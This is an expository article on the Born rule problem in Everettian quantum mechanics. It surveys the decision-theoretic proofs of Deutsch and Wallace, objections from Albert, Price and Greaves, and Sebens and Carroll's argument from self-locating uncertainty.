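# The Born rule problem in many-worlds quantum mechanics

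## The Born rule and why many worlds has trouble with it

The Born rule, which the German physicist Max Born proposed in 1926, turns the mathematics of quantum mechanics into predictions. The theory assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each possible result of a measurement, and the rule gives the probability of that result as the square of the amplitude's size. The many-worlds interpretation, which the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, holds that every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Its defenders, the Everettians, take the equations of quantum mechanics as a complete and literal description of the world. They must therefore explain what a probability could be when every possible result happens, and why it should equal the square of an amplitude's size. Philosophers and physicists have offered several answers, but none has won general agreement.

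### Amplitude, weight and probability

Take a particle with spin, a property loosely like rotation that a suitable device can measure along the vertical axis. The device gives one of two results, "up" or "down". Suppose a physicist prepares the particle in the state

√(2/3) |up⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩

The symbol |up⟩ stands for the state of a particle that would certainly give the result up, and |down⟩ for one that would certainly give down. The numbers in front are the amplitudes. Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but here both are positive real numbers. The squared absolute value of an amplitude is its weight, which is 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down. The weights of all possible results add up to 1. By the Born rule, the probability of up is 2/3, so a physicist who measures 3,000 such particles should see up about 2,000 times.

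The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains why the quantum state cannot be read as a record of ignorance, in which the particle is really up or really down and the weights measure how confident one should be of each. Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel. When a beam of atoms meets a barrier with two slits, the amplitude for an atom to arrive at a given spot on the screen beyond is the sum of one amplitude for each slit. If these are 0.1 and −0.1, an atom has a 1-in-100 chance of landing there when either slit is open alone, but never lands there when both are open. An atom that had simply gone through one slit or the other could not behave like this. Amplitudes therefore make a physical difference before anyone measures anything, and an Everettian can treat them as real features of the world, but this does not settle whether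 their squares should count as probabilities.

### A measurement without collapse

Textbooks often give two rules for how a quantum state changes. While nobody measures the system, its state follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic, so the present state fixes the later ones. When somebody measures the system, its state "collapses" at random to the part that matches the result, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Everett dropped the collapse and applied the Schrödinger equation to everything, including the measuring device and the person who reads it.

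Call that person Alice, and let |ready⟩ describe Alice and her device beforehand. If the device works, then

|up⟩ |ready⟩ → |up⟩ |Alice sees up⟩

|down⟩ |ready⟩ → |down⟩ |Alice sees down⟩

The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that a sum of states evolves into the sum of what each would have become alone. For the particle in the example it follows that

(√(2/3) |up⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩) |ready⟩ → √(2/3) |up⟩ |Alice sees up⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |Alice sees down⟩

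The final state has two parts, one with an Alice who sees up and one with an Alice who sees down. Each Alice is in an ordinary condition, and neither sees a blur of both results. The amplitudes carry over unchanged, and nothing in the equation marks either part as the real one.

In principle, two parts of a state can interfere, as the routes through the two slits do, but decoherence keeps the two Alices apart. The device's pointer scatters light and air differently when it stands at "up" than when it stands at "down". The scattered particles disturb others, and very soon an enormous number of them carry traces of the result. To make the two parts interfere again, someone would have to bring all those particles back into step, which is feasible for an atom but hopeless for a laboratory. From then on each part, called a branch, develops to an extremely good approximation as if the other were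 not there. Wallace likens a branch to a planet, a piece of reality that interacts strongly with itself and is scarcely affected by the rest. Branching also happens outside laboratories, for example when a cosmic ray both strikes and misses a strand of DNA.

In the 1980s the physicist David Deutsch added the worlds by an extra postulate rather than relying on decoherence, but he later gave up this approach. Wallace (2007) argues in *The Quantum Measurement Problem* that the theory needs no such postulate. On his view, a tiger is a pattern in the behaviour of molecules, and anything with that pattern is a tiger. Likewise, if two parts of the quantum state each contain the pattern of a laboratory with Alice in it, there are two laboratories and two Alices. Some philosophers reject this view of objects, but most of the debate over probability starts from it.

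### The incoherence problem and the quantitative problem

Suppose Alice knows all this. Before she measures, she can write down the final state, and she knows it will contain a branch in which she sees up and a branch in which she sees down. According to her textbook, the probability of up is 2/3. That can't be the probability that up will happen, because up and down are both certain to happen. The incoherence problem is to explain how talk of probability can make sense when every result is certain to occur. If Alice solves it, she still has to explain why the figure is 2/3 rather than 1/2, or 4/5, which she would get by squaring the weights and rescaling them to sum to 1. The quantitative problem is to explain why the probabilities, if there are any, should equal the weights.

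Repeating the experiment does not solve the problem. Everett showed that as the number of measurements grows, the total weight of the branches in which the share of ups differs noticeably from 2/3 shrinks towards zero. But those branches still exist, and Wallace notes that dismissing them as improbable because their weight is tiny assumes the Born rule, which is what needs justifying.

Wallace proposed the two names in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (2002) and used them again in a shorter version of the same work, *Everettian Rationality* (2003). In 2002 he described the incoherence problem as the question of how a measurement could count as indeterministic, and in 2003 as the question of how its result could count as uncertain. The difference matters because one might give up uncertainty and still keep something that functions as probability.

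### What an Everettian needs

The philosopher Hilary Greaves took that approach in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003, revised 2004). She adopted both of Wallace's names and recast the incoherence problem by asking what would go wrong if many worlds had no probabilities. In her view, the branches would still exist, and the theory would still be consistent with experiment, since it predicts a branch containing exactly the results physicists have recorded. But an Everettian would not know how to act and would have no good reason to believe the theory.

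One of her cases, adapted here to the running example, shows the difficulty about action. Alice hates olives and likes chocolate. If she signs a form before the measurement, the Alice who sees up will have to eat olives and the Alice who sees down will get chocolate. If she does not sign, neither will eat anything. If only one result were going to happen and she did not know which, she would weigh each by its probability. In many worlds both will happen, to people with an equal claim to be her successors, and she still has to decide whether to sign.

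Greaves proposes that Alice should care about her future branches in proportion to their weights. This distribution of concern, called the caring measure, replaces probability in the sum. If olives are worth −1, nothing is worth 0 and chocolate is worth +1, then signing is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so Alice should not sign. If she cared about both successors equally, signing would be worth 0 and she would have no reason to prefer either choice. Greaves draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit for the idea that Alice should care about more than one future self. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the right kind of continuity with a later person, and that two later people can both have it.

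The difficulty about belief is that a theory on which every result occurs somewhere seems to fit any record of results. If physicists had seen up in half of their trials, an Everettian could have replied that they happened to live in a branch where that occurs. Greaves conjectures that caring about branches in proportion to their weight would solve this problem too, because the caring measure would play the role in testing theories that chance ordinarily plays, but she does not regard her case for this as conclusive.

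If she is right, it hardly matters whether the caring measure counts as probability. An incoherence problem would remain only if there were no coherent way to act in a branching world, and the quantitative problem would become the question of why one should care about branches in proportion to their weight. Later writers tend to treat the two needs as separate problems. *A Challenge for Humean Everettians* (Franklin 2024) lists an incoherence, a quantitative, a practical and an epistemic problem. Wallace had a reservation about the whole approach because working physicists use the Born rule to decide what to expect, and advice about how to distribute one's concern does not obviously recover that use.

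### Is there anything to be uncertain of?

Greaves gives up uncertainty because she thinks Alice has none before the measurement. The philosopher Simon Saunders had argued by elimination in 1998 that Alice must be uncertain. Before the split, she could expect oblivion, expect to become both successors at once, or expect to become one of them without knowing which. Saunders rejected the first option because Alice has two surviving successors, and the second because nobody will experience seeing both results, so he concluded that she must be uncertain which successor she will become.

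Greaves replies that the list is missing an option, which is that Alice should expect to see up and should also expect to see down, though not both together. She shares with Saunders and Wallace the view that a later person is Alice if that person has the right causal and structural links to her. Both successors have those links, so on this view Alice will see up and will also see down, and she knows both facts. Greaves holds that being uncertain means not knowing some fact, and here there is no fact that Alice doesn't know. The question "Which of the two will I be?" wrongly assumes that Alice has only one successor, just as asking exactly where an unmeasured electron is wrongly assumes that it has an exact position. Someone who believes in souls could still find a fact that Alice doesn't know, but only by adding to the physics.

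Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, defends the view that Alice can be uncertain of her result before the measurement. One of his replies treats a person as a whole history through time. Many such histories coincide until the measurement, and Alice cannot tell which is hers. Another rewrites the state before the arrow as √(2/3) |up⟩ |ready⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |ready⟩, which looks like a description of two Alices, each already paired with a result she does not know. Both replies choose one description of a physical situation over another that fits it equally well, which seems weak support for the claim that a fact is hidden from Alice. Saunders's fallback argument concerns only behaviour. Whatever Alice does beforehand affects every branch, so she cannot prepare for up alone without leaving the Alice who sees down unprepared. She has to hedge, as uncertain people do. This is hard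 to deny, but Greaves had considered a similar argument and found it circular, because if "uncertainty" just means hedging, it cannot also be the reason why rules for hedging apply.

The two sides agree about one moment. Suppose Alice keeps her eyes shut while the device runs. Once decoherence has set in, there are two Alices, and neither knows which branch she is in. This is self-locating uncertainty, meaning that a person could know everything about the universe as a whole and still not know where in it, or in which branch, she is. The physicist Lev Vaidman drew attention to it in 1998, and *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) says that Greaves overlooked it. That criticism seems to conflict with her earlier paper, which accepts that Alice is uncertain while her eyes are shut and denies only that she is uncertain beforehand.

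### Counting branches

Whether Alice divides concern or credence (degree of belief, between 0 and 1) among the branches, an obvious rule is to treat them all alike, because each is as real as any other. This rule, called branch counting, gives every branch the same probability, whatever its weight. Greaves calls the version about caring "Egalitarianism". In the example there seem to be two branches, so the probability of up is 1/2 under branch counting, instead of the 2/3 given by the Born rule.

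Experiments contradict those numbers. Ten measurements in a row have 1,024 possible sequences of results. Branch counting gives each a probability of 1/1,024, a rule that *Many Worlds?* (2014), a review of a book of essays on Everett, calls the naive counting measure. In the great majority of long sequences, about half the results are up, whatever the amplitudes. After 3,000 measurements, nearly all the branches would show about 1,500 ups, whereas the Born rule correctly predicts about 2,000. Critics argue that many worlds itself leads to branch counting. If they are right, the experiments are evidence against many worlds.

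Everettians answer that there is no definite number of branches to count. Decoherence separates the parts of a state only approximately, so slightly different ways of dividing the state into branches work equally well, and Greaves points out that they can yield wildly different numbers of branches. How finely to divide the state is also a choice. In Wallace's illustration, a description with 100 branches may be replaced by a finer one with 10,000. If the division is too fine, the pieces interfere and no longer count as branches, but there is no sharp point at which this begins. Much branching also depends on continuous quantities such as position, so it does not happen in discrete steps.

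The ratio of up branches to down branches, like the total number of branches, depends on how finely they are divided. Suppose one division gives 50 up branches and 50 down branches. A finer one might give 4,000 and 9,000, depending on the behavior of the air in the room. The total weight of the up branches is 2/3 in both cases, because dividing a branch splits its weight among the pieces without changing the sum.

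Saunders objects that Alice cannot get two branches by counting the two readings on the dial, because heat, air currents and scattered light cause branching all the time, so a single reading covers countless branches. He also poses a dilemma for anyone who hopes that better physics will determine the number of branches. If the count includes branches of zero amplitude, it does not depend on the quantum state. If it excludes them, the tiniest change in an amplitude can alter the count by any amount, whereas decoherence and the Schrödinger equation both require continuity in the amplitudes.

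Wallace also argues that branch counting would be inconsistent even if the number of branches were definite. But ruling out one rival does not establish the Born rule. Wallace considers the paradox resolved, but is left with the puzzle of why we should use the weights when other rules are conceivable. Greaves was prepared to accept caring about branches in proportion to their weight as more or less basic, given how hard it is to devise a sensible alternative. Deutsch had been more ambitious, setting out in 1999 to prove that a rational person who believes in many worlds must use the weights.

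## The betting argument of Deutsch and Wallace

Deutsch took his method from decision theory, the study of rational choice, which infers a person's probabilities from her preferences between bets. Wallace (2005) describes the method in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*. If Alice would rather win a prize when a die shows six than win the same prize when it shows one, she thinks six more likely. If she doesn't mind which, she thinks them equally likely, and she thinks any event that is as good to bet on as "one or six" is twice as likely as six alone. Enough of these comparisons give her probabilities numerical values. The method suits an Everettian because Alice can prefer one bet to another even when she knows that every result will occur, as in the case of the olives and the chocolate.

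The statistician Leonard Savage had proved that if a person's preferences obey certain constraints, there is exactly one set of probabilities for which she always prefers the bet with the higher expected utility. One constraint is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. A bet's expected utility is the sum of its prizes' values to her, each multiplied by its probability. But Savage's theorem leaves open which probabilities she should have. She can give an apparently fair coin a 99 in 100 chance of landing heads without violating any of the constraints, so most philosophers add a separate postulate that credences should match known chances. Deutsch wanted to show that in quantum mechanics the probabilities follow without such a postulate.

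### Deutsch's proof

In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999), Deutsch considers games in which a player measures a particle and receives a payoff that depends on the result. The value of a game is the guaranteed payoff that the player would find exactly as good as playing. Deutsch makes several assumptions about value that do not mention probability. He assumes that payoffs add up, so that receiving 3 and then 4 is as good as receiving 7. He also assumes that swapping part of a game for something of equal value leaves the value of the whole unchanged, and that the values of the two sides of a bet sum to zero.

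Suppose up and down have equal amplitudes, up pays 10, down pays 0, and the game is worth V to Alice. Subtracting 10 from both payoffs gives a game that pays 0 on up and −10 on down, which must be worth V − 10. Taking the other side of the original bet pays −10 on up and 0 on down, which must be worth −V. These two new games both offer payoffs of 0 and −10 with equal amplitudes. If they have the same value, then V − 10 = −V, so V = 5, which is what the original game would be worth to someone who gave each result a probability of 1/2.

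The two games differ in which result brings the loss. Deutsch describes a game only by its payoffs and amplitudes, so he treats the two as the same game. Greaves recounts that Wallace noticed the proof needs an unstated assumption here, which he named measurement neutrality. Under this assumption, Alice is indifferent between two bets that measure the same quantity on the same state for the same rewards, even if they use different methods of measurement.

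For unequal amplitudes, Deutsch adds a side bet. In the running example, up has weight 2/3 and down has weight 1/3. Suppose up pays 10 and down pays 0. After the result up, Alice measures a second system with two equal amplitudes and wins 1 or loses 1. After down, there is no side bet. The side bet is worth nothing by the earlier result, so adding it leaves the game's value unchanged. But the combined game has three possible payoffs, 11, 9 and 0, each with amplitude √(1/3). Deutsch also extends the averaging rule to any number of equal amplitudes, so the game is worth (11 + 9 + 0)/3 = 20/3, which is 2/3 of 10. The same method works for any weights that are fractions, and he handles other weights by bounding them between fractions.

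Within months, Barnum, Caves and colleagues replied in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that Deutsch's derivation fails because it contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace thought the idea could be saved, but he considered Deutsch's axioms implausibly strong and thought Deutsch had not made clear how much the proof depends on every result occurring.

### Wallace's premises

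Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, published the following year as a book chapter, rebuilt the argument without Deutsch's additive payoffs. He treats the preparation of a particle, its measurement and the payment of prizes as a single physical process, which he calls an act. Alice has preferences between acts, and four premises about those preferences carry most of the proof:

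- Ordering: Alice can compare any two available acts, and her preferences are transitive.
- Diachronic consistency: Alice has no conflict with her future selves. Suppose that after some act each of her successors will have a choice between two further acts. If every successor would prefer the first, Alice already prefers the plan in which they all take it, and if none of them minds, neither does she.
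- Branching indifference: Alice has no interest in branching as such. If an act leaves all her successors with the reward she already has, she is indifferent between that act and doing nothing, however many branches it creates.
- State supervenience: only the resulting physical state matters. If two acts U and V turn her present state ψ into the same state, so that Uψ = Vψ, she is indifferent between them.

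Wallace also assumes that Alice can receive any prize, split her branch in any proportions by measuring a suitable particle, and destroy the record of a result. Under two continuity axioms, a small enough change to an act neither makes it unavailable nor reverses a preference. These axioms serve mainly to exclude prizes that are infinitely better or worse than others.

### From equal branches to the weights

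Suppose that up and down have equal amplitudes. In act A Alice wins a prize if the result is up, and in act B she wins it if the result is down:

A: √(1/2) |up⟩ |prize⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩ |nothing⟩

B: √(1/2) |up⟩ |nothing⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩ |prize⟩

Now let each successor erase the record of the result, for instance by throwing the apparatus away without noting what it showed. Both acts then end in the same state:

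√(1/2) |blank⟩ |prize⟩ + √(1/2) |blank′⟩ |nothing⟩

The erasure may cause some branching, but it doesn't change any successor's prize, so by branching indifference none of them minds it. By diachronic consistency, Alice doesn't mind it beforehand either, so she is indifferent between A and A with erasure, and between B and B with erasure. The two acts with erasure produce the same state, so by state supervenience she is indifferent between them, and by ordering she is indifferent between A and B. She must therefore treat up and down as equally likely.

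With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 this does not work directly, because after erasure the prize would have amplitude √(2/3) in one act and √(1/3) in the other. Wallace first splits the larger branch. The Alice who has seen up and won her prize measures another particle, whose two results, left and right, have equal amplitudes and no bearing on the prize. Since √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), the state becomes

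√(1/3) |up, left⟩ |prize⟩ + √(1/3) |up, right⟩ |prize⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |nothing⟩

There are now three branches of equal amplitude, two of which contain the prize. By the erasure argument, Alice doesn't care which two of the three they are, so she must give each branch a probability of 1/3. The winning Alice doesn't mind making the extra measurement, so by diachronic consistency the original bet was worth the same to her without it. She must therefore bet on up as if its probability were 2/3.

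The square in the Born rule comes from how branches split. When a branch of amplitude a splits into two equal parts under the Schrödinger equation, each part has amplitude a/√2, not a/2. Only the squared amplitudes add up to the same total after a split, so only they can be used as the branches' shares of that total.

By the same method Wallace proves that Alice must be indifferent between any two acts that give the same weight to each reward. He then shows that she must prefer more weight on a better reward to less, and uses this to measure how much she values each one. Give the best reward a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If she would exchange a middling reward for a bet with weight 0.6 on the best and 0.4 on the worst, its utility is 0.6. She must then rank every act by its expected utility,

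EU = Σ (weight of reward r) × (utility of r)

where the sum runs over all the rewards. An Everettian who obeys the premises thus bets exactly as an ordinary believer in the Born rule would. The theorem is about action, and Wallace leaves aside whether it also allows experiments to count as evidence for quantum mechanics.

The mathematician André Mandolesi checked the proof in detail in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015). He found several slips, including an axiom that gives absurd results as Wallace wrote it, but concluded that they could be repaired. The dispute is therefore about the premises. A later addition to *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) argues that Wallace has shown only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, and that the real question is whether to grant them.

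### Why branch counting fails

Wallace uses the premises to show that branch counting is inconsistent even if we grant that there is a definite number of branches. Suppose Alice measures a particle and wins a prize of utility 1 if the result is up. There are two branches and she wins in one of them, so by branch counting the bet is worth 1/2. Now suppose that after winning, Alice makes another measurement with two possible results, and the result makes no difference to her. There are now three branches and she wins in two of them, so by branch counting the same bet is worth 2/3.

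The winner has her prize whether or not she makes the second measurement, so she is indifferent to it. But before the first measurement, Alice's rule implies that she should pay for a promise that the winner will make the second one, and pay still more for a promise of a hundred pointless measurements. Her preferences conflict with those of the successor she is trying to benefit, which violates diachronic consistency. The conflict would disappear if the winner also wanted more copies of herself to enjoy the prize, but then the winner would violate branching indifference.

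How much this counts against her depends on whether a rational person has to accept the two premises. Wallace defends branching indifference by arguing that branching is constant, that nobody can control it, and that there is no fact about how many branches an act produces, so no one could act even approximately on a preference about their number. He compares such a preference to advising a trader to buy only shares that are going to rise, which nobody would call a rational strategy. This is a good reason to discard any rule that depends on counting branches, but a weaker reason to call the underlying preference irrational, since someone who would care about the number of branches if such a number existed seems unlucky rather than confused.

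Wallace defends diachronic consistency by arguing that actions and plans take time, so a person constantly at odds with her later selves could not carry anything out. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who asks a friend not to let her order a third glass of wine, but says that they make sense only against a background of general agreement. He even concedes that it would be callous, but not irrational, to copy oneself once, send the copy on an unpleasant errand and prevent it from shirking. He thinks the premise is compulsory for Everettian branching because it happens trillions of times a second, so the conflict would be everywhere. This argument shows that Alice must agree with her successors on most matters, but the proof requires her to agree with them on every bet it uses. A person might keep to her plans in nearly everything while making an exception for one kind of case.

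### Albert's fatness rule

The philosopher David Albert proposed a deliberately silly rule to test the argument. Under this rule, Alice multiplies the weight of each branch by her body mass there, on the ground that there is "more of her" where she is fatter. The rule doesn't require counting branches, so the lack of a definite number of branches is no objection to it.

Suppose Alice has a mass of 60 kg in both branches. The up branch then has its usual share of her concern, 2/3. If the Alice who sees up later grows to 80 kg and the one who sees down shrinks to 40 kg, the up branch's share rises to (2/3 × 80) / (2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 40) = 4/5. If Alice has bet on up, she therefore wants the winner to gain weight and the loser to slim down. By assumption, neither successor wants to change her diet. Wallace objects that Alice would have a motive to hire minders to force diets on her future selves,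 which would violate diachronic consistency.

This reply rests entirely on that premise. It does show that Albert's rule is odd, because a later change that matters to nobody at the time can alter the value of an earlier bet. Weights do not behave like this, since nothing a successor does can change the total weight of the branches that descend from her. But a follower of the rule would disagree with her successors mainly about their diets and could probably live an otherwise orderly life, so Wallace's warning that agency would become impossible seems exaggerated in this case.

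### Price's fairness between successors

The philosopher Huw Price questions whether Alice should add up weighted benefits at all. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) imagines losing his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to grow him a new one by copying his left leg, and he is willing to accept the small risks. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. Price finds this much harder to accept, and no easier when he is told that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

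Price argues that in a single world we can disregard an unlikely victim because he probably won't exist. In many worlds the victim certainly exists, whatever the weight of his branch. A bet then resembles a decision about how to treat a group of people, and many of us think it wrong to make one member of a group suffer so that most of the others get small benefits. Greaves suggested at a meeting in 2007 that a bet differs from a decision about a group because all of Alice's successors are Alice. Price answers that decision theory deals with what the person choosing cares about now, and that it doesn't matter whether the people she cares about are her future selves.

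Wallace replies that Alice can put most of this concern into her utilities. If she assigns bad outcomes much lower utility, she will refuse many bets that trade one successor's pain for the others' pleasure, while still using the weights. This fails only if she refuses to risk a terrible outcome of any weight, however small, for a modest gain. Such a refusal violates the continuity axiom, though Wallace admits that the axiom mainly serves to exclude infinite utilities and that the Born rule could be extended to allow them. The refusal would also be hard to live by, because almost anything Alice does leaves some successor badly off in a branch of tiny weight.

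Another of Price's examples is harder to accommodate. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, yet many people would think it worse because it is unfair. Alice could face the same choice for seven successors of equal weight. If each cares only about her own money, six prefer the second arrangement and the seventh is indifferent. Diachronic consistency then requires Alice to prefer it too, and adjusting the value of $1,000 or $1,100 won't change that.

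Wallace could respond as he does to a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a student prefers physics to history but likes the idea of studying each in half of her branches. If the successor who gets history would switch to physics when she could, the student's plan violates diachronic consistency. If she would keep to history, then history as part of such a plan is a different reward from history alone, and the case doesn't conflict with the Born rule. Similarly, $1,000 as part of an equal division could be a different reward from $1,000 as the smallest share. But if rewards may depend on what happens in other branches, the theorem is much weaker, and Wallace accepts that decision theory could not be applied if every reward depended on how it came about. Price himself objects that the axioms assume Alice cares only about what happens within branches. His objection doesn't depend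 on counting branches, which nobody can do, since he suggests giving every successor a claim without assigning numbers to any of them. But he grants that these ideas fall well short of a complete policy for living in many worlds.

### Greaves's doubt about measurement neutrality

Greaves accepts that decision theory applies to Alice, but Greaves's caring measure makes one of Deutsch's assumptions, measurement neutrality, harder to defend. If Alice were uncertain which single result she would see, she would hardly care how the measurement was made, as long as the chances and prizes were the same. Without that uncertainty, she knows that two devices that measure the same spin may produce quite different patterns of branches, all real and all containing people she cares about. Greaves concludes that measurement neutrality then has no adequate justification.

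Wallace's later proof derives measurement neutrality instead of assuming it. Two ways of measuring the same spin give each reward the same weight, so Alice's indifference between them follows from the theorem. But someone who shares Greaves's doubt can instead doubt the premise of branching indifference, since a person who cares how her branches are arranged has no reason to accept it. Wallace again answers that no one can track or control the arrangement. This is persuasive for differences too fine for anyone to notice, but less so for differences that a person could deliberately create.

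Mandolesi also points out that the formal version of branching indifference doesn't mention branching and covers every act that leaves the reward unchanged, including the erasures. If an act causes no branching, it is irrelevant that branching happens constantly, and the premise holds only because Wallace defines a reward to include everything Alice cares about. In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics II* (2018), Mandolesi argues that Wallace leaves "reward" and other central terms so vague that he can rely on different meanings when he defends different axioms. He concludes that the axioms are not reasonable enough to bind every rational Everettian.

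Greaves was prepared to accept the Born rule as basic, and she uses the proof only to show that doing so is coherent. If a person cares about her branches in proportion to their weight, branching alone will never make her plans conflict with her successors' wishes, and she never needs to know how many successors she has.

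## The argument of Sebens and Carroll from not knowing one's branch

The betting argument concerns what Alice should choose before a measurement. Another argument starts just after the measurement, when each Alice still has her eyes shut and can wonder which branch she is in. Vaidman drew attention to this self-locating uncertainty. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), the philosopher Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll try to prove that each Alice's credence in a result should then equal that result's weight. The Born rule would become a rule about what to believe, and the proof uses no premises about preferences.

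They argue that every realistic measurement includes such a period, even if Alice looks straight at the device. At room temperature, decoherence takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whether it happens in the apparatus or in Alice's eyes. Her brain needs tens of milliseconds to process a thought, about a billion billion times as long. She will usually learn the result before she can form an opinion about it, but there is still a fact about what credence she should have had, and she can work it out later.

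### Dr Evil and Once-or-Twice

Elga had proposed an indifference principle for people in this position. If someone knows that several people, himself included, have exactly the same experiences and apparent memories, he should give equal credence to being each of them. In Elga's example, Dr Evil is at his base on the Moon when he receives a message saying that philosophers on Earth have built a perfect replica of the base, with a duplicate of him inside. By Elga's principle, Dr Evil and the duplicate should each give a credence of 1/2 to being on the Moon.

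Applied to branches, the principle of indifference amounts to branch counting, which makes false predictions. Sebens and Carroll don't think the lack of a definite number of branches refutes the principle, because it still gives definite answers in idealised cases, and the difficulty of applying it elsewhere doesn't make those answers wrong.

Sebens and Carroll examine an idealised case called Once-or-Twice. Alice's device measures a particle for which up and down have equal amplitudes, and she does not look at the result. There are now two branches. If she is indifferent between them, giving each equal credence, her credence in down is 1/2, which agrees with the Born rule. Bob's device then measures a second particle of the same kind, but only if Alice's result was up. This splits the up branch in two and leaves the down branch whole. The three branches have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2,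 and each contains an Alice who hasn't looked. Indifference now lowers her credence in down to 1/3, while under the Born rule it stays at 1/2.

Wallace would call the shift inconsistent, and a bookmaker could exploit it. While Alice's credence in down is 1/2, she thinks it fair to win $15 on down and lose $15 on up. When it is 1/3, she thinks it fair to win $10 on up and lose $20 on down. Together the two bets cost her $5 in every branch. Sebens and Carroll answer that Dr Evil is open to the same trick. Before the duplication, he would gladly accept a bet that will pay him $100 and cost the duplicate $300. Afterwards, both would think it fair for the duplicate to win $200 and Dr Evil to lose $200. Together these bets leave each of them $100 poorer. If Dr Evil's indifference is still reasonable, such a loss doesn't show that Alice is irrational. Sebens and Carroll therefore reject diachronic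 consistency as Wallace states it, which is a premise of the betting argument.

Sebens and Carroll argue that Bob's measurement is irrelevant to Alice's question about what her detector shows, because it changes nothing about her or the detector.

### The Epistemic Separability Principle

Sebens and Carroll turn this thought into a general rule, the Epistemic Separability Principle. When someone might be any of several observers with identical experiences, her credence in being a particular one should depend only on the parts of the universe that contain those observers. Dr Evil can ignore events in the Earth's core or on Neptune, unless someone there is making another copy of him. *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty* (Carroll and Sebens 2014) gives a shorter version of the argument, using the example of a particle in a laboratory in the Andromeda galaxy. The state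 of that particle should make no difference to what Alice expects of a particle in her own laboratory.

Under the more specific quantum form of the principle, Alice's credence in a result should depend only on the reduced density matrix of herself and her detector. A reduced density matrix is a table of numbers that describes part of a larger quantum system. Physicists calculate it from the state of the whole system by summing over everything outside that part. In the running example, the table has two rows and two columns, one each for up and down. Its diagonal entries are the weights, 2/3 and 1/3. The other two entries measure how strongly the up and down parts of the state can still interfere. Each has the size √(2/3) × √(1/3) × r, or about 0.47r, where r is 1 if the surroundings are in the same state in both parts and 0 if they are in completely different states. Decoherence makes r practically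 zero, which leaves only the weights.

In Once-or-Twice, the diagonal entries are 1/2 and 1/2 both before and after Bob's measurement, so Alice's credence in down must not change. The principle doesn't yet determine what that credence should be.

### From display symbols to the Born rule

Suppose that up and down have equal amplitudes, and that a second display shows a heart if the result is up and a diamond if it is down. Alice has looked at neither display. Call this wiring 1. In wiring 2, someone has swapped the symbols:

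Wiring 1: √(1/2) |ready⟩ |up⟩ |heart⟩ + √(1/2) |ready⟩ |down⟩ |diamond⟩

Wiring 2: √(1/2) |ready⟩ |up⟩ |diamond⟩ + √(1/2) |ready⟩ |down⟩ |heart⟩

The reduced density matrix of Alice and the detector is the same in both wirings, so her credence in down must be the same in both. The reduced density matrix of Alice and the second display is also the same in both, so her credence in a heart must be the same too. But the heart branch is the up branch in wiring 1 and the down branch in wiring 2. Writing P₁ and P₂ for her credences in the two wirings, we get

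P₁(up) = P₁(heart) = P₂(heart) = P₂(down) = P₁(down)

so she must give each result a credence of 1/2.

Suppose up has weight 2/3 and down has weight 1/3, and a further measurement, like Bob's, splits the up branch into two equal parts. Alice's credence in up can't change, because the reduced density matrix of Alice and the detector doesn't change. There are now three branches, each of weight 1/3, and three displays: the detector, a second display that shows a heart or a diamond, and a third that shows a club or a spade. Sebens and Carroll compare two ways of connecting the displays.

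| Branch | Wiring A | Wiring B |
|---|---|---|
| First | up, diamond, club | up, heart, club |
| Second | up, heart, spade | up, heart, club |
| Third | down, heart, club | down, diamond, spade |

In both wirings, down, diamond and spade each have a weight of 1/3. The reduced density matrix of Alice and any single display is therefore the same in A as in B, and so is her credence in each of these symbols. In wiring B, all three symbols mark the same branch, so her credences in them must be equal. They must therefore also be equal in wiring A, where the symbols mark three different branches. These are the only branches, so each gets a credence of 1/3. Up occurs in two of them, so it gets 2/3.

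The method works for any weights that are fractions, and for other weights if credence varies smoothly with the amplitudes. It also excludes the rule of squaring the weights and rescaling them, because that rule gives a credence of 4/5 for up before the extra split and 2/3 after it. The mathematics is close to Wallace's, but Alice ignores the irrelevant details instead of erasing them.

*Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* (Chua and Chen 2023) extends the proof to a universe whose fundamental state is a density matrix. Such a state can be a mixture, which physicists normally read as ignorance about which state a system is in. In one example, the universe is an even mixture of a state in which up and down have equal weight and a state in which the particle is certain to be down. After the measurement, up has a weight of 1/4 and down 3/4, and an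 argument with four displays gives Alice the same credences. Ordinary ignorance and quantum probability then have a single source. But the extension depends on the original principle, so it can't help justify that principle.

### Whether the principle is justified

Sebens and Carroll call their derivation provisional because they consider the principle well motivated but not beyond doubt. One weakness is the exception for new copies. Without it, if a third Dr Evil were created on Neptune, Dr Evil and his first duplicate would each have to keep a credence of 1/2, and the third would get zero. Yet Bob's measurement also increases the number of Alices, and the quantum form of the principle makes no exception for it. They explain that nobody ends up with a credence of zero in this case, since the new Alices can share the credence the up branch already had. They concede that this doesn't fully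 vindicate the principle, and that the change could conceivably matter.

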